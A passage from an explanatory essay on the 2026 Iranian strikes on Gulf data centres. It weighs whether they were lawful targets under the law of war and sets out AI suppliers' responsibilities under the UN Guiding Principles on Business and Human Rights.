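The Revolutionary Guard said the Gulf sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon does host the Maven Smart System, according to RUSI, but a company's military contracts do not make all its property a lawful target, so Iran would have needed evidence about these particular buildings. The Intercept found it unclear whether they had any military use. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), thought they were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) more cautiously says that the public record does not show that the sites met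 the test for a lawful target. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that on 31 March Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies that included Microsoft, Google, Palantir and Nvidia.

The same data center may hold hospital records and targeting software, a problem that Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls a "dual-use trap". Like a power grid that serves both a naval base and a city, the data center can be a lawful target, but the proportionality rule requires the attacker to take into account the patients who could die if a hospital loses its records. Lost bank payments are harder to count as harm under this rule, because it does not cover mere inconvenience.

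Cloud companies make this calculation harder by keeping copies of important systems in several places. If military software can move to another site within minutes, destroying one building may bring little advantage. An attacker who wants to stop the software may have to hit several sites at once, which would also disable the backups that hospitals and banks rely on. The strikes in the Emirates impaired two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's local region.

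The law also requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. They could do this by putting military work in separate buildings, which would cost more, and by telling hospitals to keep a copy of essential records elsewhere. Civilian customers have no easy way to learn whether they share a building with military work.

### The UN business principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not binding, but they set a higher standard for companies than criminal law does. Under the principles, a company should look for harm it might cause or contribute to, and for harm directly linked to its products through a customer. It should try to prevent that harm, report on what it has done and help to provide a remedy if it contributed. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses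 as a matter of legal compliance, and respect the law of war when it operates in a conflict.

For an AI supplier, this means asking before the sale how the customer has treated civilians and what it will do with the model. The supplier should check again when a war starts or the customer asks for a new use. If credible reports of unlawful strikes appear, the supplier should investigate and use whatever leverage it has, such as withholding an upgrade. If that fails, it should consider ending the contract, after weighing the harm that doing so could cause, for example to a hospital covered by the same contract.

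Secrecy can make the first steps impossible, and a clause that bars the company from suspending service removes much of the leverage it needs for the later ones. A company that takes the principles seriously therefore has to negotiate access to information and a right to withdraw before it signs the contract.
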